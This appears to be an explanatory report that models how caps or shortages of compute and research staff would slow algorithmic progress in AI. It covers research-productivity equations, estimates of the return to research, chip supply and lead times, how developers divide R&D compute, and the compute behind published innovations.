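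In the long run, though, A remains lower than it would have been by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is 2 in this example. When A grows 3-fold a year, that is a delay of about 7.6 months, the same as the delay in research effort. The two delays are equal whatever the values of λ and β, because a higher return to research makes the loss bigger but also makes A grow faster. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) has a similar result for whole economies, in which the resources allocated to research affect the level of output and the transition, while long-run growth depends on population growth and on the elasticities of idea production, which correspond to λ and β here.

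Suppose λ and β are both 1, and one developer suddenly loses half its research effort while another's effort stops growing. For about the first fourteen months, the developer that suffers the cut is slightly behind. After that, it is ahead. So over two years, the cut could constrain progress less than the freeze, even though the freeze removes no existing effort.

Whether effort returns to its *old path* after a cut also makes a large difference. Jones solves the equation for any history of research effort:

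A^β = A_0^β + β × (the sum over time of m × R^λ)

A developer that loses half its effort in the first year, and then returns to the level it would otherwise have reached, loses half of that year's contribution to this sum if λ is 1, and 29 per cent if λ is 0.5. After five years, A is 242 instead of 243 if λ and β are both 1, or 236 instead of 243 if both are 0.5. The early loss hardly matters because effort triples every year and is much larger by the end. A temporary cut causes a lasting delay only if it also lowers later effort, for example because the developer can't buy chips or recruit people any faster than before.

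Research effort could also keep shrinking. Jones models a declining population and finds that knowledge approaches a ceiling. If effort halved every year in the example where λ and β are both 1, algorithmic efficiency would never rise above about 2.6 times its starting level. There would be no such ceiling if effort stopped growing but held steady.

### Combining staff, compute and AI labour

The equation has a single research input, R, but a developer uses staff, chips and AI systems. Some authors count only one input. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues count only experiment compute, which they consider plausible if compute is the main bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs using each one's share of the developer's research budget.

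Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on experiment compute and $1 billion on staff. One per cent more compute costs $30 million, and one per cent more staff costs $10 million. If both increases raised R by the same amount, the developer could save money without lowering R by buying less compute and hiring more people. It can no longer save money this way when one per cent more compute raises R three times as much as one per cent more staff.

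To turn this into elasticities, Cunningham and colleagues choose a scale for R on which one per cent more of every input gives one per cent more R. Nothing is lost by this choice, because λ takes care of any tendency for bigger efforts to be less productive. The elasticity of R is then 0.75 for compute and 0.25 for staff, the same as their shares of spending. Growth in research effort is an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by spending:

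g_R = 0.75 × g_E + 0.25 × g_L

If compute triples and staff double every year, research effort grows 2.7-fold a year (g_R = 1.00). If compute then stops growing while hiring continues at the same rate, research effort grows only about 1.2-fold a year (g_R = 0.17). With a return to research of 1, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to 1.2-fold a year too. A real calculation would need a third term for AI research labour, weighted by the developer's spending on running it.

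These numbers depend on the developer choosing its inputs well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if it chooses badly, the shares at least reflect what its managers believe about the value of people and chips. That is useful evidence, but managers in a field this new could be badly wrong.

Spending shares are least reliable under the limits this rule might help to assess. When a cap or shortage stops a developer from buying all the chips it wants at the going price, another chip is worth more to the developer than it costs, so the share of spending on compute understates the weight compute should have. Shares from before the limit are a better guide to its first effects. As the limit tightens, the weights may change, depending on how easily staff can replace compute.

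Growth in research effort can also be measured as growth in total research spending minus growth in the prices of the inputs. This avoids having to know each input's share, but it requires constructing a price index. Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing index that fits, since the price of computing falls quickly and researchers' wages do not.

### Estimating the return to research

On a balanced growth path, the return to research is g_A divided by g_R. Cunningham and colleagues use this ratio in their September 2026 calibration. They set g_A to ln 3, based on the 3-fold yearly progress that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. They assume that staff and experiment compute both grow about 3-fold a year, so g_R is also ln 3 however the two are weighted. The return to research is therefore 1.

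The estimated return depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as Ho guessed in February 2026, the return is 2.1. With Tadepalli's pooled estimate of 2.5-fold, it is 0.83. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of staff growth ranging from 2-fold to 3-fold a year, but these count all employees, not only researchers. Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold for OpenAI. With that figure, and equal spending on staff and compute, g_R would be 0.78 and the return would be 1.4.

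The growth rate for experiment compute is inferred from the world's total stock of AI chips, which grew an estimated 3.3-fold a year, but developers could be devoting a rising or falling share of those chips to experiments. The dates also don't match well, since the estimate of 3-fold algorithmic progress only runs to 2023 and the staff figures cover 2022 to 2025.

The estimate of g_R leaves out research labour done by AI because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. Even a small share of spending could matter, because this input is growing so fast. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for AI coding work rose 100-fold in six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 9.2 a year. If such work made up 5 per cent of research spending and everything else tripled yearly, g_R would be about 1.5 instead of 1.1. If measured progress were still 3-fold a year, the estimated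 return to research effort would then be 0.73.

That figure would be misleading even if every input to it were correct, because g_A/g_R equals the return only when the pace of progress is steady. The adjustment rule gives the general formula:

λ/β = g_A/g_R + (d(ln g_A)/dt) / (β g_R)

The simple ratio understates the return when progress is speeding up and overstates it when progress is slowing down. In the example where effort growth drops to 1.5-fold a year and β is 1, the ratio after one year is 1.7, although the true return is 1. If effort resumes tripling after a 50 per cent cut, the ratio on the day of the cut is 0.5. An estimate of the return made shortly after a limit took effect would therefore mostly reflect when it was made. Cunningham and colleagues defend the steady-path assumption for the past, when progress was fairly smooth, but do not expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate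 research substantially.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason to doubt historical estimates. Research effort and training compute grew together, so some of the improvement credited to research may have needed larger training runs. The return to research when compute is fixed would then be lower than estimates from past data, and forecasts based on those data would understate the slowdown from a compute limit. Chan and colleagues also list possible errors in the other direction, including neglecting improvements made after pre-training.

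### When AI progress feeds back into research effort

The examples so far treat R as something a limit can hold still. But if better AI systems make research more productive, R will keep growing even when a developer has the same staff and the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues built their calibration to find out whether this effect could sustain an acceleration by itself. The condition is:

(return to research) × (response of R to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to A) > 1

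The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capabilities and is based on the joint benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. A one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. With a return to research of 1, progress would accelerate if each extra point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a 4-fold gain in productivity from Claude, which works out to 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect each further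 point to have a larger effect.

Even below the threshold, the feedback would reduce the slowdown after a developer stopped adding staff and chips. At 9 per cent a point, R would rise by about 0.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in A. In the example with λ and β of 1, the pace of progress two years after the freeze would then be about 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. If the true figure is lower, the pace would be closer to 1.4-fold.

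The equation itself may also not hold after a large increase in AI labour. With a constant λ, every doubling of R speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large R already is. Epoch AI's head of economics, Phil Trammell, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements in sequence. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer: the people and machines available, or the tools and methods for dividing work among them.

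This objection matters less for limits on staff or compute than for an intelligence explosion. Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the tighter constraint. If so, taking inputs away would slow progress roughly as the equation implies. The exception would be a developer that already had more AI researchers than it could coordinate, which could lose some of them with little effect on its progress.

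Chan and colleagues have a broader concern that AI researchers are applying the equation to a technology that improves several-fold a year, when economists have tested it mostly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

The equation also describes a whole field, whereas a limit may apply to one company. Jones warns against using the model for single countries, since Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only through ideas that their own researchers invent. An AI developer that reads its rivals' papers and hires their staff does not rely only on its own ideas either. Suppose a company doing a fifth of the world's AI research lost half its effort. If ideas spread freely and λ is 1, total effort would fall by 10 per cent, and progress would slow only from 3-fold to 2.7-fold a year. The more the leading companies keep their methods secret, the more of the loss would fall on the company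 itself.

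## What past research shows about returns to effort

Most of the evidence on returns to research comes from fields that employed more researchers every decade. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines a field's research productivity as its growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. If ten people once improved a technology by 5 per cent a year, and the same improvement now takes twenty people, research productivity has halved.

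The best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also looked at other industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply in all of them.

If steady progress requires more and more researchers, then β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is above zero. The return to research, λ/β, can still be high. If the 18-fold increase in chip researchers took about 43 years, their number grew by roughly 7 per cent a year, while chip density grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.35 a year. The ratio of these rates is about 5, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density.

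For the US economy, the return looks far lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014, when total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research inputs by 5.15 per cent. The ratio of these growth rates is 0.27, so doubling research inputs would eventually raise productivity by about a fifth. Some of the gap between 5 and 0.27 arises because the two figures measure different outputs, and doubling chip density is worth much less than doubling everything an economy produces from the same labour and capital.

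### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns in four areas of software. For each one they took a published rate of efficiency improvement and counted the people who had written papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
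| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error, and a more efficient algorithm needs less practice. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest way to ship goods.

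The intervals are wide because Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for efficiency growth in each field. They started from a very vague prior, with 90 per cent of its probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it on that figure. The highest estimate in the table is also one of the most weakly supported. It relies on a study of SAT solvers, which concluded that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted this into a doubling of efficiency every two years by assuming the rate of Moore's law.

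The data were much better for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with 255 measurements of its strength and daily counts of the test games its developers used to check proposed changes. Stockfish is the only case studied in which the input is experiments instead of people, so it is arguably the most relevant to what a compute shortage would do. The best fit has a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If this estimate of λ is right, halving the number of tests would at first slow Stockfish's progress by about 24 per cent.

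Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort overstates the return when efficiency is growing faster than the effort can sustain. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent, which would give a return of 2.4. But according to the fitted equation, its efficiency growth would eventually have slowed to about 19 per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 1 for AI could be too high for the same reason.

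In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated returns to effort for language models using two measures of effort. Counting papers gave a central estimate above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. The second measure combined OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew at a logarithmic rate of 1.3 a year from 2022 to 2025, with its staff numbers, which grew at 0.85. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, research effort grew at 1.15 a year. They estimated algorithmic progress at 1.1 a year, and dividing this by the growth in effort gives a return just under 1.

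### When inputs stop growing

Even with a return to research effort above 1, progress in a field can slow when its inputs stop growing. The table assumes that λ is 1, that research effort has been tripling every year, and that algorithmic efficiency, A, starts at 1. It shows A over the next five years if effort keeps tripling and if effort stays constant.

| Return to research | A if effort keeps tripling | A if effort stays constant |
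|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 243 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 59,000 | 42 |

A higher return leaves the field with more progress in absolute terms. But in every row the field makes only 34 per cent of the logarithmic gain it would otherwise have made, and its logarithmic growth rate halves after 11 months. For a field that was growing steadily before its effort stopped growing, the general formula is:

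time for the pace to halve = 1 / (λ × g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of effort before the halt, and the return no longer appears. If λ is 1, the pace would take about 15 years to halve in chips and 19 years in the US economy. It would halve much sooner in AI because AI's inputs have grown much faster. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, though, the halving time in the example would be 28 months instead of 11.

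Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different threshold of 1. They ask whether a 1 per cent rise in A makes further additions to A more than 1 per cent larger when inputs stay fixed. In the notation used here, that requires a negative β, which means ideas get easier to find. Past estimates for traditional industries and software imply that β is positive, so growth would fade.

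When AI systems do the research and their effective number grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates only if the return itself exceeds 1. The research group Forethought has used Erdil and colleagues' estimates to study this case. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) relies heavily on them to model the speed-up after AI takes over AI research. So does an earlier paper in which Eth and Davidson argue that self-reinforcing progress is plausible.

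Ho and Whitfill doubt that the estimates can be used so directly, because if AI systems multiplied research labour while experiment compute stayed fixed, about two-thirds of research effort by weight would not grow. They therefore divide the returns by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. According to Epoch AI, Eth and Davidson object that the estimates assume algorithmic progress of only 3-fold a year. With 10-fold progress and OpenAI's inputs, the return would be 2.0, which is still below 1 when divided by three.

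### Problems with the evidence

Estimated returns depend on how researchers define effort. In a January 2017 draft of their study, Bloom and colleagues reported that Moore's law required 75 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, compared with 18 times in the published version. Using the draft's figure over the same 43 years would lower the estimated return for chips from about 5 to 3.5. They also left out some promising cases, including the falling price of light, because they could not count all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

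In AI, a narrow count of research effort misses ideas that come from outside it. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research staff and compute have grown more slowly at universities than at the leading companies. If so, including universities would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the estimated return to it.

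Leaving out compute probably causes an error in the other direction. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply that the number of authors in computer vision grew about 1.9-fold a year. If experiment compute in the field grew as fast as OpenAI's later did, and had the same weight of 0.67, the estimated return would fall from 1.44 to about 0.85. Nobody knows how fast experiment compute in computer vision grew, but a plausible guess moves the return below the threshold that matters for Forethought's argument.

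Even perfect counts might not show what causes what. In the US data, the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of such data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. They could not reject, at the usual statistical standard, the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Few people would believe that hypothesis, but their reasons have to come from outside these data.

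The Stockfish data do show a statistically significant link (p = 0.004), perhaps because testing and efficiency rose less closely together. But developers may test more when they have a promising idea, in which case some of the progress caused the testing. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but did not find one they trusted.

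### A test from language models

If more effort produces faster progress, progress should speed up when inputs grow unusually fast. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, summarises the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues as finding that compute growth accelerated, but finding no evidence that algorithmic improvement sped up or slowed down. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, thinks algorithms probably improved at a roughly constant rate.

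Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress had changed by letting it shift once in their statistical model, at the start of a chosen year. They repeated this for each year from 2016 to 2020. The central estimate of the rate was always higher after the cutoff, but only slightly, except for the 2017 cutoff, where the difference was large. Researchers introduced the transformer that year, and Ho and colleagues think this design was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, so a single invention may explain much of the difference.

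This is weak evidence against a link between effort and progress. Ho and colleagues call their own test "statistically under-powered", and another of their checks gave a very imprecise estimate from only part of the data. When they excluded transformers, which removed roughly half the models, the estimated halving time was 8.8 months, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −30.6 months, which would mean that algorithms were getting worse, to 34.8 months.

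The compute in question is also training compute, which may not have grown in line with experiments or staff. Ho and colleagues describe only a brief acceleration, with a sharp rise around 2018 and 2019 followed by a return to earlier growth rates. Under the growth equation, even such a jump in research effort would speed up progress only temporarily. A strong link could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, and the result fits a weak link equally well.

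### Cases of shrinking inputs

The best evidence on limits would come from measuring a field's progress after it lost research inputs for reasons unrelated to that progress. None of these studies reports such a case. The amount of Stockfish testing varied from day to day, but Erdil and colleagues fitted one equation to the whole record and did not examine what happened after testing dropped.

Progress in linear programming slowed sharply. Ho and colleagues cite a review by Bixby in which better algorithms made one solver over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7-fold a year. Koch and others later found only a ninefold improvement from around 2001 to 2020, or 1.12-fold a year. The two studies are not fully comparable, and the ninefold figure leaves out much of the benefit of solving problems that had previously been intractable, but the difference is still very large. Erdil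 and colleagues' figures imply that the number of authors was still growing by about 7 per cent a year in the later period, so a shrinking field does not explain the slowdown. If AI progress slowed after a limit on chips or hiring, the slowdown alone would therefore not show that the limit had caused it.

Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the most likely reason. But developers can hold the size of their final training runs steady while spending more on experiments, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if research effort stopped growing.

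Ho and Whitfill propose gathering the missing evidence by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. Because the budgets would be random, they would not depend on how promising each researcher's ideas were. The experiment would still be small compared with a leading company's research.

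## Research compute: its growth, its uses and the effect of having less

Without an experiment that measures the effect of a compute shortage, researchers have to infer it from how much compute developers buy, what they use it for, and how much slower they think they would work with less.

### The supply of chips

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly 6-fold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips goes on sale.

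An older Epoch AI estimate instead measures the total capacity of the world's AI chips, which grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, equivalent to doubling every seven months. That average includes the surge of 2023. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that total capacity more recently grew only 2.6-fold in a year.

Total compute capacity would keep growing even if chip production stopped growing. After a year in which capacity grows 2.6-fold, chips sold that year make up about 62 per cent of the total. If sales then stayed level, capacity would still grow 1.6-fold in the next year and 1.4-fold in the year after, ignoring chips that wear out. Capacity would stop growing only if sales fell to the level needed to replace old chips.

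New capacity grows partly because buyers spend more and partly because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90 per cent interval 36 to 66 per cent). Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. In the same data, quarterly spending rose 1.8-fold a year, from about $22 billion in early 2024 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. If a funding squeeze held spending level, growth in new capacity would therefore slow to perhaps 1.5-fold a year.

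Several things could slow the growth in compute. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. AI computing also uses tens of gigawatts of power worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. Local opposition to new data centres is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

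Money may become a constraint too. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year is nearly $700 billion, and that even this does not buy enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

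### Lead times

Epoch AI has also argued that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer. Investors prefer to fund compute in stages and see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait.

| Investment | What the developer has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
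| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

When Epoch AI made this estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would arrive around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that determined developers can move faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas such a project would typically take one to two years.

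So far, investors have been bolder than this argument suggests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year, and Epoch AI estimates that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the slowest items in the table are still to come. If OpenAI kept tripling its budget, it would spend over $300 billion a year by 2028, and the new chip factories needed to supply it would have to be under construction already.

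The leading developers can also increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five had 45 per cent and expanded 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in under three years, and could then grow no faster than the supply. A slowdown in chip production might therefore take some years to affect the companies that do the most expensive research.

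### Where a developer's compute goes

Developers have to divide their chips between research and customers. In 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research got 60 per cent. Customer demand may now be reducing that share. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If a company tripled its compute but research fell from 60 to 50 per cent of the total, its R&D compute would grow only 2.5-fold.

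Most R&D compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024, starting from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs of models OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 to March 2025, a window that roughly allows for the delay between training and release.

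GPT-4.5 had the most expensive final training run. Epoch AI thinks the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or 10 per cent of R&D compute spending. If the $1 billion for research was the full amount spent on research compute, the share would be 12 per cent, so the conclusion does not depend much on that assumption.

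When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
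| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain, because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be at least 12.2 per cent.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, and three companies are too few to show whether Denain and Wu were right.

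These shares overstate the role of experiments for two reasons. First, the spending outside final runs also covers other work, such as generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Second, the shares measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments got half as many operations out of each dollar as the final run did, a final run with 10 per cent of the spending would account for 18 per cent of the operations.

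Even so, a developer whose compute stops growing could still greatly expand its final runs by diverting compute from experiments. If final runs take a tenth of its R&D compute and experiments take the rest, halving experiments would free enough for final runs 5.5 times as large, while cancelling all final runs would expand experiments by only 11 per cent. A company under pressure to release a better model could therefore keep increasing its training compute for a year or two by cutting back on research, and its products would keep improving while its algorithmic progress slowed.

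AI systems that do research work also need the same chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. Better chips and software help meet this demand. Li's figures imply that a given amount of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. But a gain of that size cannot keep up with monthly doubling for long, so either the doubling will stop or other uses of the chips will shrink.

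### Why experiments need scale

Small experiments need few chips, but their results don't always hold for large models, which limits how much of its research a developer can do with them. Muon's compute-equivalent gain was about 1.9 in Moonshot's small runs, but it would fall to about 1.3 at 10^25 operations if the curves fitted to those runs continue unchanged. Rounding in the published exponents alone means the gain at that scale could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6. A developer that wants a better estimate before an expensive final run has to test at a larger scale.

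The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and the highest estimate is now 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a developer wants its most important tests to use at least a thousandth of the compute of its final run. If the compute for final runs grows 4.3-fold a year and the compute for experiments grows threefold, the developer can run 30 per cent fewer of these tests each year. If the compute for experiments grows only 2.5-fold, the developer can run 42 per cent fewer.

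Cunningham and colleagues list as an open question whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. Developers screen most ideas in small runs and test only a few at large scale, so the large tests may take up a modest part of the budget. If the need does rise, a limit that stopped final runs from growing would also remove the need for ever larger tests, which would soften the limit's effect on research. A shortage that cut experiments while final runs kept growing would do the most damage to research.

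Some experiments need many chips but few operations. Engineers testing a new way of splitting a model across thousands of chips need the chips only long enough to measure the speed and confirm that the results are unchanged.

### What published innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI tried to measure how much compute it takes to develop a new technique. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were built on. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were the best open models when released and their developers described the training in detail. The list covers model designs, data processing, optimizers, number formats and methods for spreading work over many chips.

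For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. The total for the paper that introduced the transformer is 4 × 10^19 operations. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The transformer's inventors trained each model on a single machine with eight chips, which had a combined speed of 85 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of one H100's.

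Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check that it learned as well as before. But several needed a lot of hardware. One method for training across many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27 innovations, the operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), which Barnett rounds to a doubling in the abstract. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Barnett estimates that performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper computing explains only part of this growth. Researchers with more chips may simply run bigger experiments, so the trend doesn't necessarily reflect how much compute they needed.

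Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on the total operations a developer may use in a period, or on the hardware it may own. Either capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 or capping hardware at eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

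Barnett's list looks different when sorted by date. GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 operations, and the table shows how many innovations used less compute than that, and how many fell below two higher thresholds.

| Published | Innovations | Below 10^21 operations | Below 10^22 | Below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 2021–2022 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
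| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 36 | 18 | 24 | 29 |

None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have been possible under the lowest cap, at least as researchers developed them. Developing them took a median of about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. With a budget of 10^21 operations a month, an example Barnett gives, an experiment of that size would take ten years. The result for eight H100s has a similar weakness, because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 innovations, none of them from 2024. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, eight H100s would need well over a year for 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

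If each innovation gave the same compute-equivalent gain, losing half of them would halve the logarithmic rate of progress, and a pace of 3-fold a year would fall to 1.7-fold. Barnett does not estimate the gain from each innovation. If the compute-intensive ones tended to give larger gains, the loss would be greater.

Barnett expects that if current trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 operations and a thousand H100s, so caps at those levels may slow progress. Those amounts would still be a small fraction of what frontier developers use.

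The caps would be more restrictive than they look, because the papers describe successful experiments but leave out failed runs, later validation at scale and the earlier research on which an innovation depends. The missing compute could be large. At the prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, 1.2 × 10^23 operations cost about $300,000. Z.ai spent about $190 million in a year on R&D compute other than final runs, enough for some 600 sets of experiments of that size. If every innovation had taken ten times the published compute, 14 of the 36 would have fitted under a cap of 10^21 operations, compared with 18 in Barnett's count. The drop is modest because nine of the innovations needed almost no compute.

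Barnett also had to leave out closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They work at the largest scale, so their innovations probably take more compute, which would again make caps more restrictive than his figures suggest. The effect of leaving out post-training is harder to predict. Post-training used much less compute than pre-training when Barnett wrote, but developers have been using more compute for it.

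Barnett also leaves out how researchers would adapt to having less compute, which works in the opposite direction. The research Barnett looked at was by people who had plenty. People with less would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different ideas. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But DeepSeek could learn from what OpenAI had already shown to be possible. If a cap applied to every developer, none would have a better-equipped leader to learn from.

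### Estimates from researchers' judgement

Forecasters who model a compute limit need an elasticity, which is the percentage by which research effort falls when experiment compute falls by 1 per cent and staff numbers stay the same. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses 0.4, based on interviews and surveys. The survey for *AI 2027* gave 0.43, and some other forecasters assume 0.5.

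An answer about a large change in compute is easy to convert into such an exponent. If ten times the experiment compute would give 2.5 times the research effort, the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 2.5, or 0.4. Factors of 2.7 and 3.2 give exponents of 0.43 and 0.5. Two reasonable people might disagree by more than the spread of these three values, since one could expect a factor of 2, which gives an exponent of 0.3, and the other a factor of 4, which gives 0.6.

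These are judgements about situations that few researchers have experienced. Someone who has just received more chips may know roughly how much they helped, but would find it harder to judge the effect of losing nine-tenths of them. The answer also depends on how much time people have to adapt. In the first month after a cut, a team would have to abandon experiments designed for more compute, but after a year it would have redesigned them.

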